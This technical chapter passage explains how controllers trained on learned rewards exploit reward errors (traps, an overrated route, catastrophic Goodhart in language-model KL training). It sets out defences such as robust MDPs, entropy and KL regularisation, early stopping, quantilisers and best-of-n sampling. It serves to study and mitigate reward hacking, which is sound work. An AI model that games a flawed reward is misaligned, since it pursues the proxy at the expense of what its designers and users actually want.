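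The controller would still choose the traps over the goal even if the trap reward had a large error. With Singha's discount factor of 0.95, returning to a trap every second step is worth about $4/(1-0.95^2)=41$, ignoring a small penalty per step, while the goal is worth at most 10. The observed trap reward would have to fall from 4 to about 1 before going to the goal became the better plan.

Singha's remedy divides each action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators. With this change, trap visits fell by 93.6 per cent. If the divisor were 5 for the trap and 1 for the goal, the trap plan would score about 8 and the goal 10. The controller, which previously favoured the trap by 31, would then favour the goal by about 2.

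The experiment is an easy test of this remedy because Singha programmed one of the annotators to give erratic rewards on trap squares, so disagreement between annotators indicated where the traps were by design. A controller can also avoid traps without completing the task. On the smallest grid, the average discounted true return was $-4.0$, which is what a controller would get by taking all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and never reaching the goal.

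## Training a controller to tolerate reward error

The calculations in the last two sections start from a finished controller. A designer can instead build the reward error into the training objective. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of rewards that the data and assumptions allow, and write $V^{\pi}_r$ for the value of a controller $\pi$ under a reward $r$. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ V^{\pi}_{r}(s_0)$$

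The solution comes with a certificate, because if the true reward is in $\mathcal R$, its true value is at least this maximum. When the model is also uncertain, the pair of reward and model ranges over a set, and researchers call the problem a robust Markov decision process.

The simplest set of possible reward errors lets every reward be wrong by up to the same amount, independently of the others. Training against this set doesn't help, because the worst case lowers all rewards equally and leaves the ranking of controllers unchanged. Robust training changes the controller only if the possible error is larger for some actions than for others, or if the errors of different actions depend on each other.

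### Why the best controller may randomise

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example of dependent errors. It has one state and two actions, and either the first action has reward 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. A controller that always takes the same action has a worst-case value of 0. A controller that picks its action by a fair coin toss at every step averages a reward of 0.5 per step in both cases, which gives a discounted value of 5 with $\gamma=0.9$.

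Flipping a coin helps because no reward in the set is bad for both actions at once, and because the worst case is chosen before the coin lands. If the two errors were independent, both actions could give a reward of 0 and randomising would not help.

The example also assumes that the controller does not observe its rewards while acting. If it did, it could identify the action with the higher reward after one step, and its guaranteed value would rise to 9.5. Grand-Clément shows that this advantage disappears when the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set then includes a reward of 0.5 for both actions, in which case observing the rewards does not help the controller choose between them.

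### Rectangularity

A set of rewards is rectangular if the errors in one state place no restriction on the errors in any other. The Bellman equation needs this property because it works one state at a time. With a rectangular set, the designer can find the worst error in each state separately, and all of these errors can occur together. A stricter version also requires independence between actions, which guarantees that some optimal controller never randomises.

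Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. It has two rooms and one unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1, and only the first step counts. In the first room, one action gives a reward of $1-t$ and the other gives $-1$. In the second room, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives $2t-1$.

A robot that starts in the second room should always take the safe action, because the risky action may give a reward of $-1$. If the robot instead starts in either room with equal probability, the best controller takes the risky action half the time in the second room, because a high $t$ lowers the reward in the first room but raises the reward of the risky action. This guarantees an average reward of 0.25, while always taking the safe action guarantees 0. The best action in the second room therefore depends on where the robot might have started, so no single controller is best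 from every start.

Treating the two rooms as independent would restore a single best controller, but the set would then include the impossible case of $t=1$ in the first room and $t=0$ in the second. This would lower the guaranteed value from 0.25 to 0.

When only the reward is uncertain, the designer avoids this drawback. A controller's value is the sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, multiplied by the effective horizon, so it is linear in the rewards. For a finite list of candidate rewards, the robust problem becomes a linear program that finds the occupancy with the highest minimum value over the list. The designer then computes the action probabilities as $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$.

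The ellipsoid from regression also works. Its errors are not rectangular, because the same weights $\theta$ determine the reward in every state. Let $\bar\phi_d=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$ be the average features that a controller encounters. The designer then maximises

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\hat\theta^{\top}\bar\phi_d-\beta\sqrt{\bar\phi_d^{\top}V^{-1}\bar\phi_d}\Big)$$

over all possible occupancies, where $V$ is the data matrix from the regression. This is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle. It gives the best controller for a given distribution of starting states, so the designer has to solve it again if the robot will start elsewhere.

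### From a set of rewards to a penalty

For rectangular sets, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) gives a method that removes the minimisation.

Fix a controller $\pi$ and let the true reward be $r+\delta$, where the errors $\delta(s,\cdot)$ in state $s$ may be anything in a set $\mathcal D_s$. The error changes the expected reward in that state by $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\delta(s,a)$. The support function of a set gives the highest score that any member can reach in a chosen direction:

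$$\sigma_{\mathcal D_s}(y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal D_s}\sum_a y(a)\,\delta(a)$$

The worst error therefore lowers the expected reward by $\sigma_{\mathcal D_s}(-\pi_s)$, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in $s$. Because the set is rectangular, the worst errors can occur in all states together, and the worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big]\Big)-\sigma_{\mathcal D_s}(-\pi_s)$$

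This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the learned reward, minus a penalty, called a regulariser, that depends only on the action probabilities. The designer chooses an error set, works out its support function once, and trains with the resulting penalty.

- If every error is at most $\epsilon$, the penalty is $\epsilon$ whatever the controller does, which is why this set has no effect on training.
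- If the limit $\epsilon(a)$ differs between actions, the penalty is $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\epsilon(a)$. This amounts to deducting each action's margin from its reward.
- If the errors in a state lie in a Euclidean ball, $\sum_a\delta(s,a)^2\le\alpha^2$, the penalty is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$. The norm $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a controller that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt n$ for one that spreads its choice evenly over $n$ actions, so this penalty rewards spreading.

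Derman and colleagues also show how to train with the ball penalty using policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly. The only change is to replace each Q-value with $Q(s,a)-\alpha\,\pi(a|s)/\|\pi_s\|$, where $Q$ is the worst-case Q-value of the current controller. The deduction is larger for actions that the controller already takes more often. The training data can come from the known dynamics, so there is no need to simulate the worst case.

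### Routes A and B with a Euclidean ball

Take a single step with learned rewards of 0.80 for A and 0.78 for B and an error ball of radius 0.05. If the robot takes A with probability $p$, its worst-case reward is

$$0.80\,p+0.78\,(1-p)-0.05\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives, for a gap $g$ between the two rewards and a radius $\alpha$ larger than $g$,

$$p=\frac12\left(1+\frac{g}{\sqrt{2\alpha^2-g^2}}\right)$$

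With $g=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is 0.647, so the robot takes A about 65 per cent of the time. Its worst-case reward is 0.756, compared with 0.750 if it always took A. The worst error lowers A's reward by 0.044 and B's by 0.024. Both are then 0.756, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

The table shows how the solution changes with the radius. The third column is the reward lost if the learned rewards are right, and the last is the improvement in the worst case, both compared with always taking A.

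| Radius | Probability of A | Lost if the rewards are right | Gained in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 77% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 51% | 0.010 | 0.137 |

At a radius of 0.05, the robot loses slightly more in the expected case than it gains in the worst case. At 0.50, the trade-off looks far better, but only if the designer believes the errors could be that large.

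The loss stays small because A and B are almost equally good. Route C has a reward of 0, so hedging with it would give up much more reward, and the robot does not use it at any radius in the table. In general, the worst error lowers the reward of every action the robot uses to a common level $\lambda$, and the robot takes each of these actions with probability proportional to $r(a)-\lambda$. The robot starts using route C only when $\lambda$ falls below 0, which requires a radius above 1.12.

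### Entropy regularisation

The most common penalty in practice has a different origin. Designers add it mainly to make a controller try many actions while it learns. The entropy of the action probabilities is

$$H(\pi_s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$$

which is 0 for a controller that always takes the same action and $\ln n$ for an even choice among $n$ actions. Entropy regularisation adds $\tau H(\pi_s)$ to the reward at each step, where the number $\tau$ is the temperature. The best controller is then the softmax of the Q-values:

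$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

Here $Q$ includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, trains controllers with this objective.

An ordinary controller can switch completely when two actions tie. A softmax controller changes gradually, and Derman and colleagues cite a general reason: for any strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate, the best action probabilities are Lipschitz in the Q-values. For the softmax the constant is easy to work out. A reward error of at most $\epsilon$ moves every Q-value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as it does without the bonus, and the action probabilities then move in total variation by at most

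$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}$$

The robot that chooses its route once has Q-values of 8 for A and 7.8 for B. If its learned rewards for these routes are swapped, A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.80. Route C can be ignored because its probability is about 0.0002 even at temperature 1.

| Controller | Probability of A, correct rewards | Probability of A, swapped rewards | Value lost, correct | Value lost, swapped |
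|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.176 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.110 |

A reward error of 0.02 changes the Q-values by 0.2. At temperature 1, the bound then allows the action probabilities to change by at most 0.1, and the actual change is almost exactly that. At temperature 0.1, the actual change is 0.76, but the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1.

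The two losses add up to 0.2 in every row, so raising the temperature only moves loss from the case where the robot has the ranking wrong to the case where it has it right. If the ranking is right nine times out of ten, the average losses are 0.020, 0.039 and 0.092, so the most stable controller also has the highest average loss. Only the probability of choosing each corridor is stable. A robot that takes A 55 per cent of the time still uses both corridors, so engineers have to check both.

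### Which reward errors the entropy penalty covers

Since the ball penalty comes from an error set, it is natural to look for the set behind the entropy penalty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive one. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from a reference controller $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ chooses evenly among the actions, the best controller is the same softmax as before. (Other references keep the controller near known behaviour, which is a subject of its own.)

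Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the learned reward minus the true one, so that a positive $\Delta$ means a disappointment. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the controller's true value is at least its penalised value under the learned reward whenever, in every state,

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\tau}\le1$$

The reason is an inequality that holds for all action probabilities:

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\Delta(s,a)\le\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\|\pi_{0,s})+\tau\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\tau}$$

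The left side is the expected disappointment in one step. The condition makes the last term zero or negative, so the expected disappointment cannot exceed the penalty the objective already subtracts.

The exponential gives more weight to falls in reward than to rises, so when $\pi_0$ chooses evenly, this set allows falls in a state only if the rises there add up to more. That makes it very different from a ball around the learned reward. If we treat the robot's choice between A and B as a single step with rewards of 8 and 7.8, then at temperature 0.1 the value of A may fall by at most 0.069, however much B rises. A fall in both is outside the set, even if it is tiny. The swap in the table is also outside the set at every temperature, because A falls by 0.2 and B rises by only the same amount. The guarantee therefore does not cover the softmax controller's behavior after a swap, which the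 table shows.

The boundary of the set depends on the temperature and the reference controller. The worst error inside it also depends on the trained controller, and equals $\tau\ln(\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s))$. At temperature 0.1, this error lowers A by 0.057 and raises B by 0.143, so both are worth 7.943 and the robot is again indifferent. Derman and colleagues obtain a smaller set for the same penalty, and its limits depend on the controller's action probabilities. With either set, a designer cannot pick an error bound such as 0.05 in advance, train with entropy, and claim that the controller's penalised value holds for every error within the bound. Every ball around the learned reward includes a small fall in all rewards at once, which lies outside both sets.

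Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, offer a form that a certificate can use more easily. They allow every reward error but attach a price to it. The penalised optimum equals the lowest sum, over all alternative rewards, of the best ordinary value under that reward and the price of changing to it. The controller from regularised training is also exactly optimal for the reward that attains this minimum. For the entropy penalty and a single step, the price is

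$$\tau\Big(\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}-1\Big)$$

For any error, the true value is at least the penalised value minus a deduction for the error. For the swapped routes at temperature 1, the penalised value is 7.905 and the deduction is 0.020, so the robot is guaranteed 7.885 and actually gets 7.890. At temperature 0.1, the deduction rises to 0.276, and the guarantee of 7.667 is well below the actual 7.824.

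All these figures use the KL penalty. The plain entropy bonus leads to the same controller, but it adds to the objective instead of subtracting from it. At temperature 1, the robot's objective with the entropy bonus is 8.60, although no route is worth more than 8, so it would be wrong to report 8.60 as a guaranteed value even if the rewards were perfect. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the choice also affects the theory. The set for plain entropy excludes the learned reward itself, and Eysenbach and Levine had earlier concluded from this set that more regularisation could make a controller less robust. With the KL penalty, more regularisation gives a larger set.

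### Choosing the radius or the temperature

The radius of an error set should come from the data. If a procedure produces a set that contains the true reward with probability 95 per cent, then the robust controller achieves at least its worst-case value over that set with probability at least 95 per cent, because it can fall short only when the true reward is outside the set. Grand-Clément sets the same argument as an exercise for uncertain models.

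Suppose that each reading of the reward for route A or B has normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. With $n$ readings per route, the two errors together lie in a ball of radius $2.45\times0.5/\sqrt n$ with probability 95 per cent. In the one-step problem, 600 readings per route give the radius of 0.05, and the robot takes A with probability 65 per cent. With 2,400 readings the radius halves and the probability rises to 84 per cent, and from about 3,750 readings the robot always takes A. If a controller doesn't hedge less as it gets more data, someone probably chose its radius by judgement instead of calculating it from the data.

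A temperature has no such link to measured error, so the designer has to choose it by its effects. Another of Grand-Clément's exercises shows that, with $n$ actions, the KL penalty towards a uniform choice lowers the optimal value by at most $\tau\ln n/(1-\gamma)$, or $\tau\ln n$ if there is only one decision to make. Lowering the temperature reduces this maximum loss but loosens the Lipschitz bound, because small errors can then change the action probabilities by a large amount.

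These two requirements can conflict. Suppose we allow the robot that chooses once to lose at most 0.1 in value, and allow a reward error of 0.01 to move its probabilities by at most 0.1. The first formula requires a temperature below 0.14, and the second requires one above 0.5. But at a temperature of 0.5 the robot loses only 0.08, because A and B are so close. The first formula allows for any set of routes, so a designer who can compute the loss directly should do so.

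A temperature that is harmless in one problem can also do serious damage in another. At temperature 1, the robot that chooses once almost never takes C, because the Q-values of A and C differ by 8. If it chooses again at every step, they differ by only 0.8, so the robot takes C 18 per cent of the time and its value falls from 8 to 6.4. The gaps between Q-values are even smaller for controllers that act many times a second, so a temperature copied from a slower task may make them act almost at random.

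The clearest sign that a controller is too cautious is that it regularly uses an action that is bad under every plausible reward. For a weaker sign, the designer can score the robust and ordinary controllers with the learned reward, then score each with its own worst reward in the set, as in the table of radii. If the robust controller does much worse than the ordinary one under the learned reward and only slightly better under the worst rewards, the penalty is too strong or has the wrong shape. Brekelmans and colleagues compared strong and weak regularisation in a small grid world with a reward of 5 for a pill and −1 for stepping in water. With strong regularisation, the controller withstood large reward changes but had a lower penalised value. With weak regularisation, it hardly differed from a controller with no penalty.

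### When the model is uncertain too

Derman and colleagues extend the equivalence to errors in the transition probabilities. If the reward errors in a state lie in a ball of radius $\alpha_r$ and the transition errors in a ball of radius $\alpha_P$, the penalty becomes

$$\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\|V\|\big)\,\|\pi_s\|$$

where $\|V\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared values over all states. A wrong transition matters only through the value of the state it leads to, so the penalty for model error has to contain the value function, which is itself unknown until the penalty is fixed. The designer therefore updates both together, and Derman and colleagues prove that the updates converge if $\alpha_P$ is small enough.

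The requirement that the radius $\alpha_P$ be small enough is demanding. One of their conditions keeps it below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This bound is 0.011 for 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$. Their other condition limits the radius to a minimum over pairs of vectors, whose interpretation they call unclear. This minimum equals the smallest transition probability out of the state. If the model gives any next state zero probability, as most models of physical systems do, the permitted radius is zero and the proof no longer applies.

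The ball also contains changes that are not possible errors. Transition errors sum to zero, since probability that leaves one state has to arrive in another, but the ball doesn't require this. If a system has two states that are both worth 8, no transition error can change the expected value of the next state, yet with $\alpha_P=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the penalty is about 0.10 per step. Adding a constant to every reward would also change the penalty. The spread of the values, which bounded the loss from model error earlier, would be a better measure here than their size.

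The penalty's advantage is speed. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues computed the worst-case value of a fixed controller with the penalty and with a method that solved a minimisation at every update, and got the same answer. Finding the best controller took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 119 seconds with the other method. Grand-Clément lists faster algorithms for several common error sets, so the advantage over the best alternative is probably smaller. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the work with a learning algorithm that does not need a model and is proven to converge, and with a neural-network version for larger problems.

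Rectangularity matters more for model error than for reward error, because the value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément proves that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of a fixed controller can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this in reasonable time for all large problems.

If a rectangular set is not convex, the controller may need memory to achieve the best guarantee. Suppose one of two buttons always leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the robot returns to the buttons after each visit. If it doesn't know which button is which and cannot remember past visits, its best strategy is to press at random, which guarantees a value of 2.4 with $\gamma=0.9$. With memory, it can try one at random, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.3. A designer who considers a short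 list of candidate models should therefore let the controller use its history.

Grand-Clément also shows that evaluating a fixed controller can be NP-hard when the reward depends on the next state and both reward and model are uncertain, even if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. Most papers avoid this by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Potential-based shaping makes the reward depend on the next state, but the shaping terms cancel along a run under any transition probabilities. A designer can therefore remove the shaping before setting up the robust problem without losing anything.

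## Limiting how hard the learned reward is optimised

Robust training gives a guarantee only if the true reward lies within the range of errors it allows for. When the learned reward may be badly wrong somewhere, that range has to be so wide that the guarantee is worthless. Ordinary training, meanwhile, will steer the controller towards the error, as with the robot that scored route C at 1.00 instead of 0. A designer who can't rule out such an error can still get a guarantee by optimising the learned reward less, either stopping early or keeping the new controller close to one that people already trust.

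### Controllers as points and rewards as directions

A controller's occupancy is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain the effect of too much optimisation. The occupancies of all possible controllers form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube, whose corners are the occupancies of controllers that never randomise. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the polytope has $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions.

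A controller's value is linear in its occupancy, so a reward acts as a direction. The value rises as the occupancy moves in that direction and stays the same as it moves at right angles to it. Optimising a reward fully means going to the corner of the set of achievable occupancies that is farthest in the reward's direction.

The robot that chooses once has three routes, so its polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. The angles below are again between rewards with each reward's average subtracted.

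### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose training moves the point in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the learned reward. If the angle between the learned and true rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises too.

When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to bend and follow the face. If the new direction is more than 90° from that of the true reward, which may happen, the true reward falls while the learned one keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in learned reward per unit of distance never increases along such a path. Each bend turns the path further from the direction of the learned reward, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

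Suppose the robot that learned 0.78 for A, 0.79 for B and 0 for C starts by choosing evenly among the routes, which has a true value of 5.27. Optimising the learned reward first moves the robot away from C until it takes only A and B, about equally often, and the true value reaches 7.90. Further optimisation moves it from A to B, which has the highest learned value but a true value of 7.80. The fall is small because A and B have nearly the same true value.

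### A stopping rule

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$. Let $d_0,d_1,\dots$ be the occupancies of successive controllers during training, and let $M\hat R$ be the learned reward projected onto the directions in which occupancies can differ. The rule is to stop at the first $d_i$ for which

$$\frac{\hat R\cdot(d_{i+1}-d_i)}{\|d_{i+1}-d_i\|}<\sin\theta\,\|M\hat R\|$$

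The left side is the learned reward gained per unit of distance in the next step. If that step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the projected learned reward, the left side equals $\|M\hat R\|\cos\varphi$. Training therefore continues only while $\cos\varphi\ge\sin\theta$, which means $\varphi\le90°-\theta$. The true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the learned one, so it makes an angle of at most $\varphi+\theta\le90°$ with the step. A step within 90° of a reward cannot lower it, so no step taken before training stops lowers the true reward.

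The rule also stops no earlier than it must if every step has to be safe. Once the inequality holds, tilting the learned reward away from the next step by $\theta$ gives a possible true reward that the step would lower. (The pseudocode that Karwowski and colleagues print has the inequality reversed, so an implementer should follow their theorem.)

For the robot, the learned and true rewards are 1.9° apart, and the edge from A to B makes an angle of 89.4° with the learned reward. These angles sum to more than 90°, so the rule stops at the edge and keeps the value of 7.90.

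The rule loses some reward when the learned reward is more accurate than the designer assumed. Suppose the learned rewards are exactly right, but the designer can only show that the angle is at most 2°. The path reaches the same edge and should now turn towards A, but the rule stops it there, and the robot gets 7.90 instead of 8. The path would continue to A only if the angle bound were below about 1.26°.

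For rewards of length 1, Karwowski and colleagues bound the loss by the diameter of the polytope minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance travelled. For the robot with correct rewards, this bound is about 6.5, while the actual loss is 0.1.

When the next step is unsafe, a designer can gather better information about the reward, refine the learned reward and continue, rather than stop for good. Karwowski and colleagues describe such a procedure and prove that it reaches the controller that is optimal under the true reward if the bound on the angle shrinks to zero.

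### How often the fall occurs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in gridworlds, a gridworld with a cliff, systems with random transitions, and trees, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each system they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to get ten learned rewards at a range of angles to the true reward. They optimised each learned reward harder in stages, in one method by reducing an entropy bonus, and recorded the true reward at each stage.

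Over 30,400 data points, the true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of cases. Drops tended to be larger at wider angles and with discount factors closer to 1, while the number of states made no significant difference. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3 per cent is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward would fail.

With early stopping, no drop occurred, but stopping early often sacrificed a lot of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in the random systems to 44 per cent in the cliff world. The losses were very uneven. The median in the random systems was about 0.1 per cent, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward.

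The rule used the actual angle between the two rewards, which a designer would not know. The angle is one of the STARC distances and is as hard to estimate as the others. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no rule.

### Quantilisers

Early stopping does not help the robot that overrates route C. Its learned and true rewards are 174° apart, so the true reward falls from the first training step. With a valid bound on the angle, early stopping would mean not training at all.

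A quantiliser doesn't need a bound on the angle, but it does need a base distribution over actions that people already trust, such as the recorded choices of human operators. The designer picks a fraction $q$ and ranks the actions by learned reward, and the quantiliser samples from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), motivates it with the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

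The guarantee takes one line to prove. Restricting a distribution to a part that has probability $q$ multiplies each remaining probability by at most $1/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Using a quantiliser does not require knowing what the harm is or which actions cause it. In the terms of the earlier loss bounds, the quantiliser caps the density ratio at $1/q$.

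Suppose the base distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.500, 0.499 and 0.001, and the learned reward wrongly ranks C first, then A, then B. With $q=0.1$, the top tenth of the probability consists of C's 0.001 and 0.099 of A's 0.500. The robot therefore takes C 1 per cent of the time and A 99 per cent, for a true value of 7.92, compared with 0 under full optimisation and about 7.89 under the base distribution. The expected loss from taking C rises from 0.008 under the base distribution to 0.08 under the quantiliser, which is exactly the factor of ten that the bound allows.

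| Fraction $q$ | Probability of C | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base itself) | 0.1% | 7.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.92 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 7.20 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

The true value rises and then falls here too. A designer who doesn't know how bad the worst action is cannot locate the peak, so has to choose $q$ by judging how much harm the base distribution does. If the base already does serious harm one time in a thousand, $q=0.1$ may raise this to one in a hundred.

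The factor $1/q$ applies to a single choice. A controller that quantilises separately at each of ten steps with $q=0.1$ can make a harmful sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base. The designer should therefore quantilise over whole plans, which is harder because there are many more plans than single actions. A quantiliser also never takes an action that the base never takes, so it cannot find a new solution.

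Best-of-$n$ sampling, a similar method already common with language models, draws $n$ answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the base model, so $n$ corresponds to $1/q$. With $n=10$, the robot's true value is again 7.92, but with $n=1000$ the robot takes C 63 per cent of the time and the true value falls to 2.94.

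*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts two measures of this method. The selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model under the learned reward with probability $n/(n+1)$, which rises with $n$, even though the regret under the true reward can grow roughly with $\sqrt n$. The paper's variant randomises the selection to protect private data. When the reward errors are normally distributed, the variant's average overestimate of the reward levels off instead of growing with $n$.

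### Penalising distance from a reference controller

Most training of language models on human preferences uses a softer restraint. The designer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference controller $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before this training:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is the most popular form of regularisation, and most implementations use it as of 2026.

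The inequality behind the entropy penalty also shows that limiting the KL divergence limits the average overestimate. If $\Delta$ is the learned reward minus the true one, its average under $\pi$ is at most $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ plus $\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta/\tau}]$ for every $\tau>0$. The second term depends only on the distribution of errors under the reference $\pi_0$. If they are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $\tau$ gives a bound of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With $s=0.5$ and a divergence of 2, the learned reward overstates the true one by at most 1 on average, however large the error is on individual answers.

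For tasks with many steps, it matters what the designer compares. The usual penalty compares action probabilities and averages over the states visited. The robot that chooses once makes only one real decision, so this average dilutes even a complete change of route. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare occupancies instead, and they replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence

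$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d(s,a)-d_0(s,a)\big)^2}{d_0(s,a)}$$

where $d$ and $d_0$ are the occupancies of the new and reference controllers.

Their guarantee rests on a correlation. Suppose the learned and true rewards have a correlation $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference controller visits. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The learned reward then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new controller can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore, in units of standard deviations,

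$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{learned improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r=0.9$ and $\chi^2=1$, any improvement in the learned reward above 0.44 guarantees an improvement in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which extends this work, states that the penalty's strength in the original units is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the learned reward's standard deviation under the reference.

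Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. Penalising divergence between occupancies gave a higher true reward than training without a penalty in all four, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. They estimated the divergence with a neural network, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the trained controllers.

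Estimates of the correlation can be misleading. Suppose the robot's reference controller is the base distribution above, which chooses route C with probability 0.001, and the designer compares the learned and true rewards on 500 of its choices. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is route C. In that case the two rewards agree perfectly on the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1, the penalty is zero, and the robot takes C. The real correlation is about $-0.2$, because the disastrous outcome on C outweighs the agreement on the other two routes despite C's low probability.

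### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat the KL penalty

The KL bound above is useful only if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta/\tau}]$ is finite for some $\tau$. This expectation is infinite for every $\tau$ when the overestimates are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the failure is complete. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference controller, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some controller reaches the target within the budget. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down the rest. These rare rewards contribute at least $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

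$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\hat R>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. The table uses $c=10$, with a heavy tail where $\Pr(\hat R>t)=t^{-3}$ and a light tail where $\Pr(\hat R>t)=e^{-t}$. In every row, the average learned reward rises by about 10 or more.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
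|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the controller behaves like the reference 99.99 per cent of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes when the divergence is near zero, even though the learned reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

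They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose true quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 for mediocre answers (those within 1 of the average) and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers with extremely high learned rewards, the average quality tends to zero, because mediocre answers with large errors are far more common than excellent answers.

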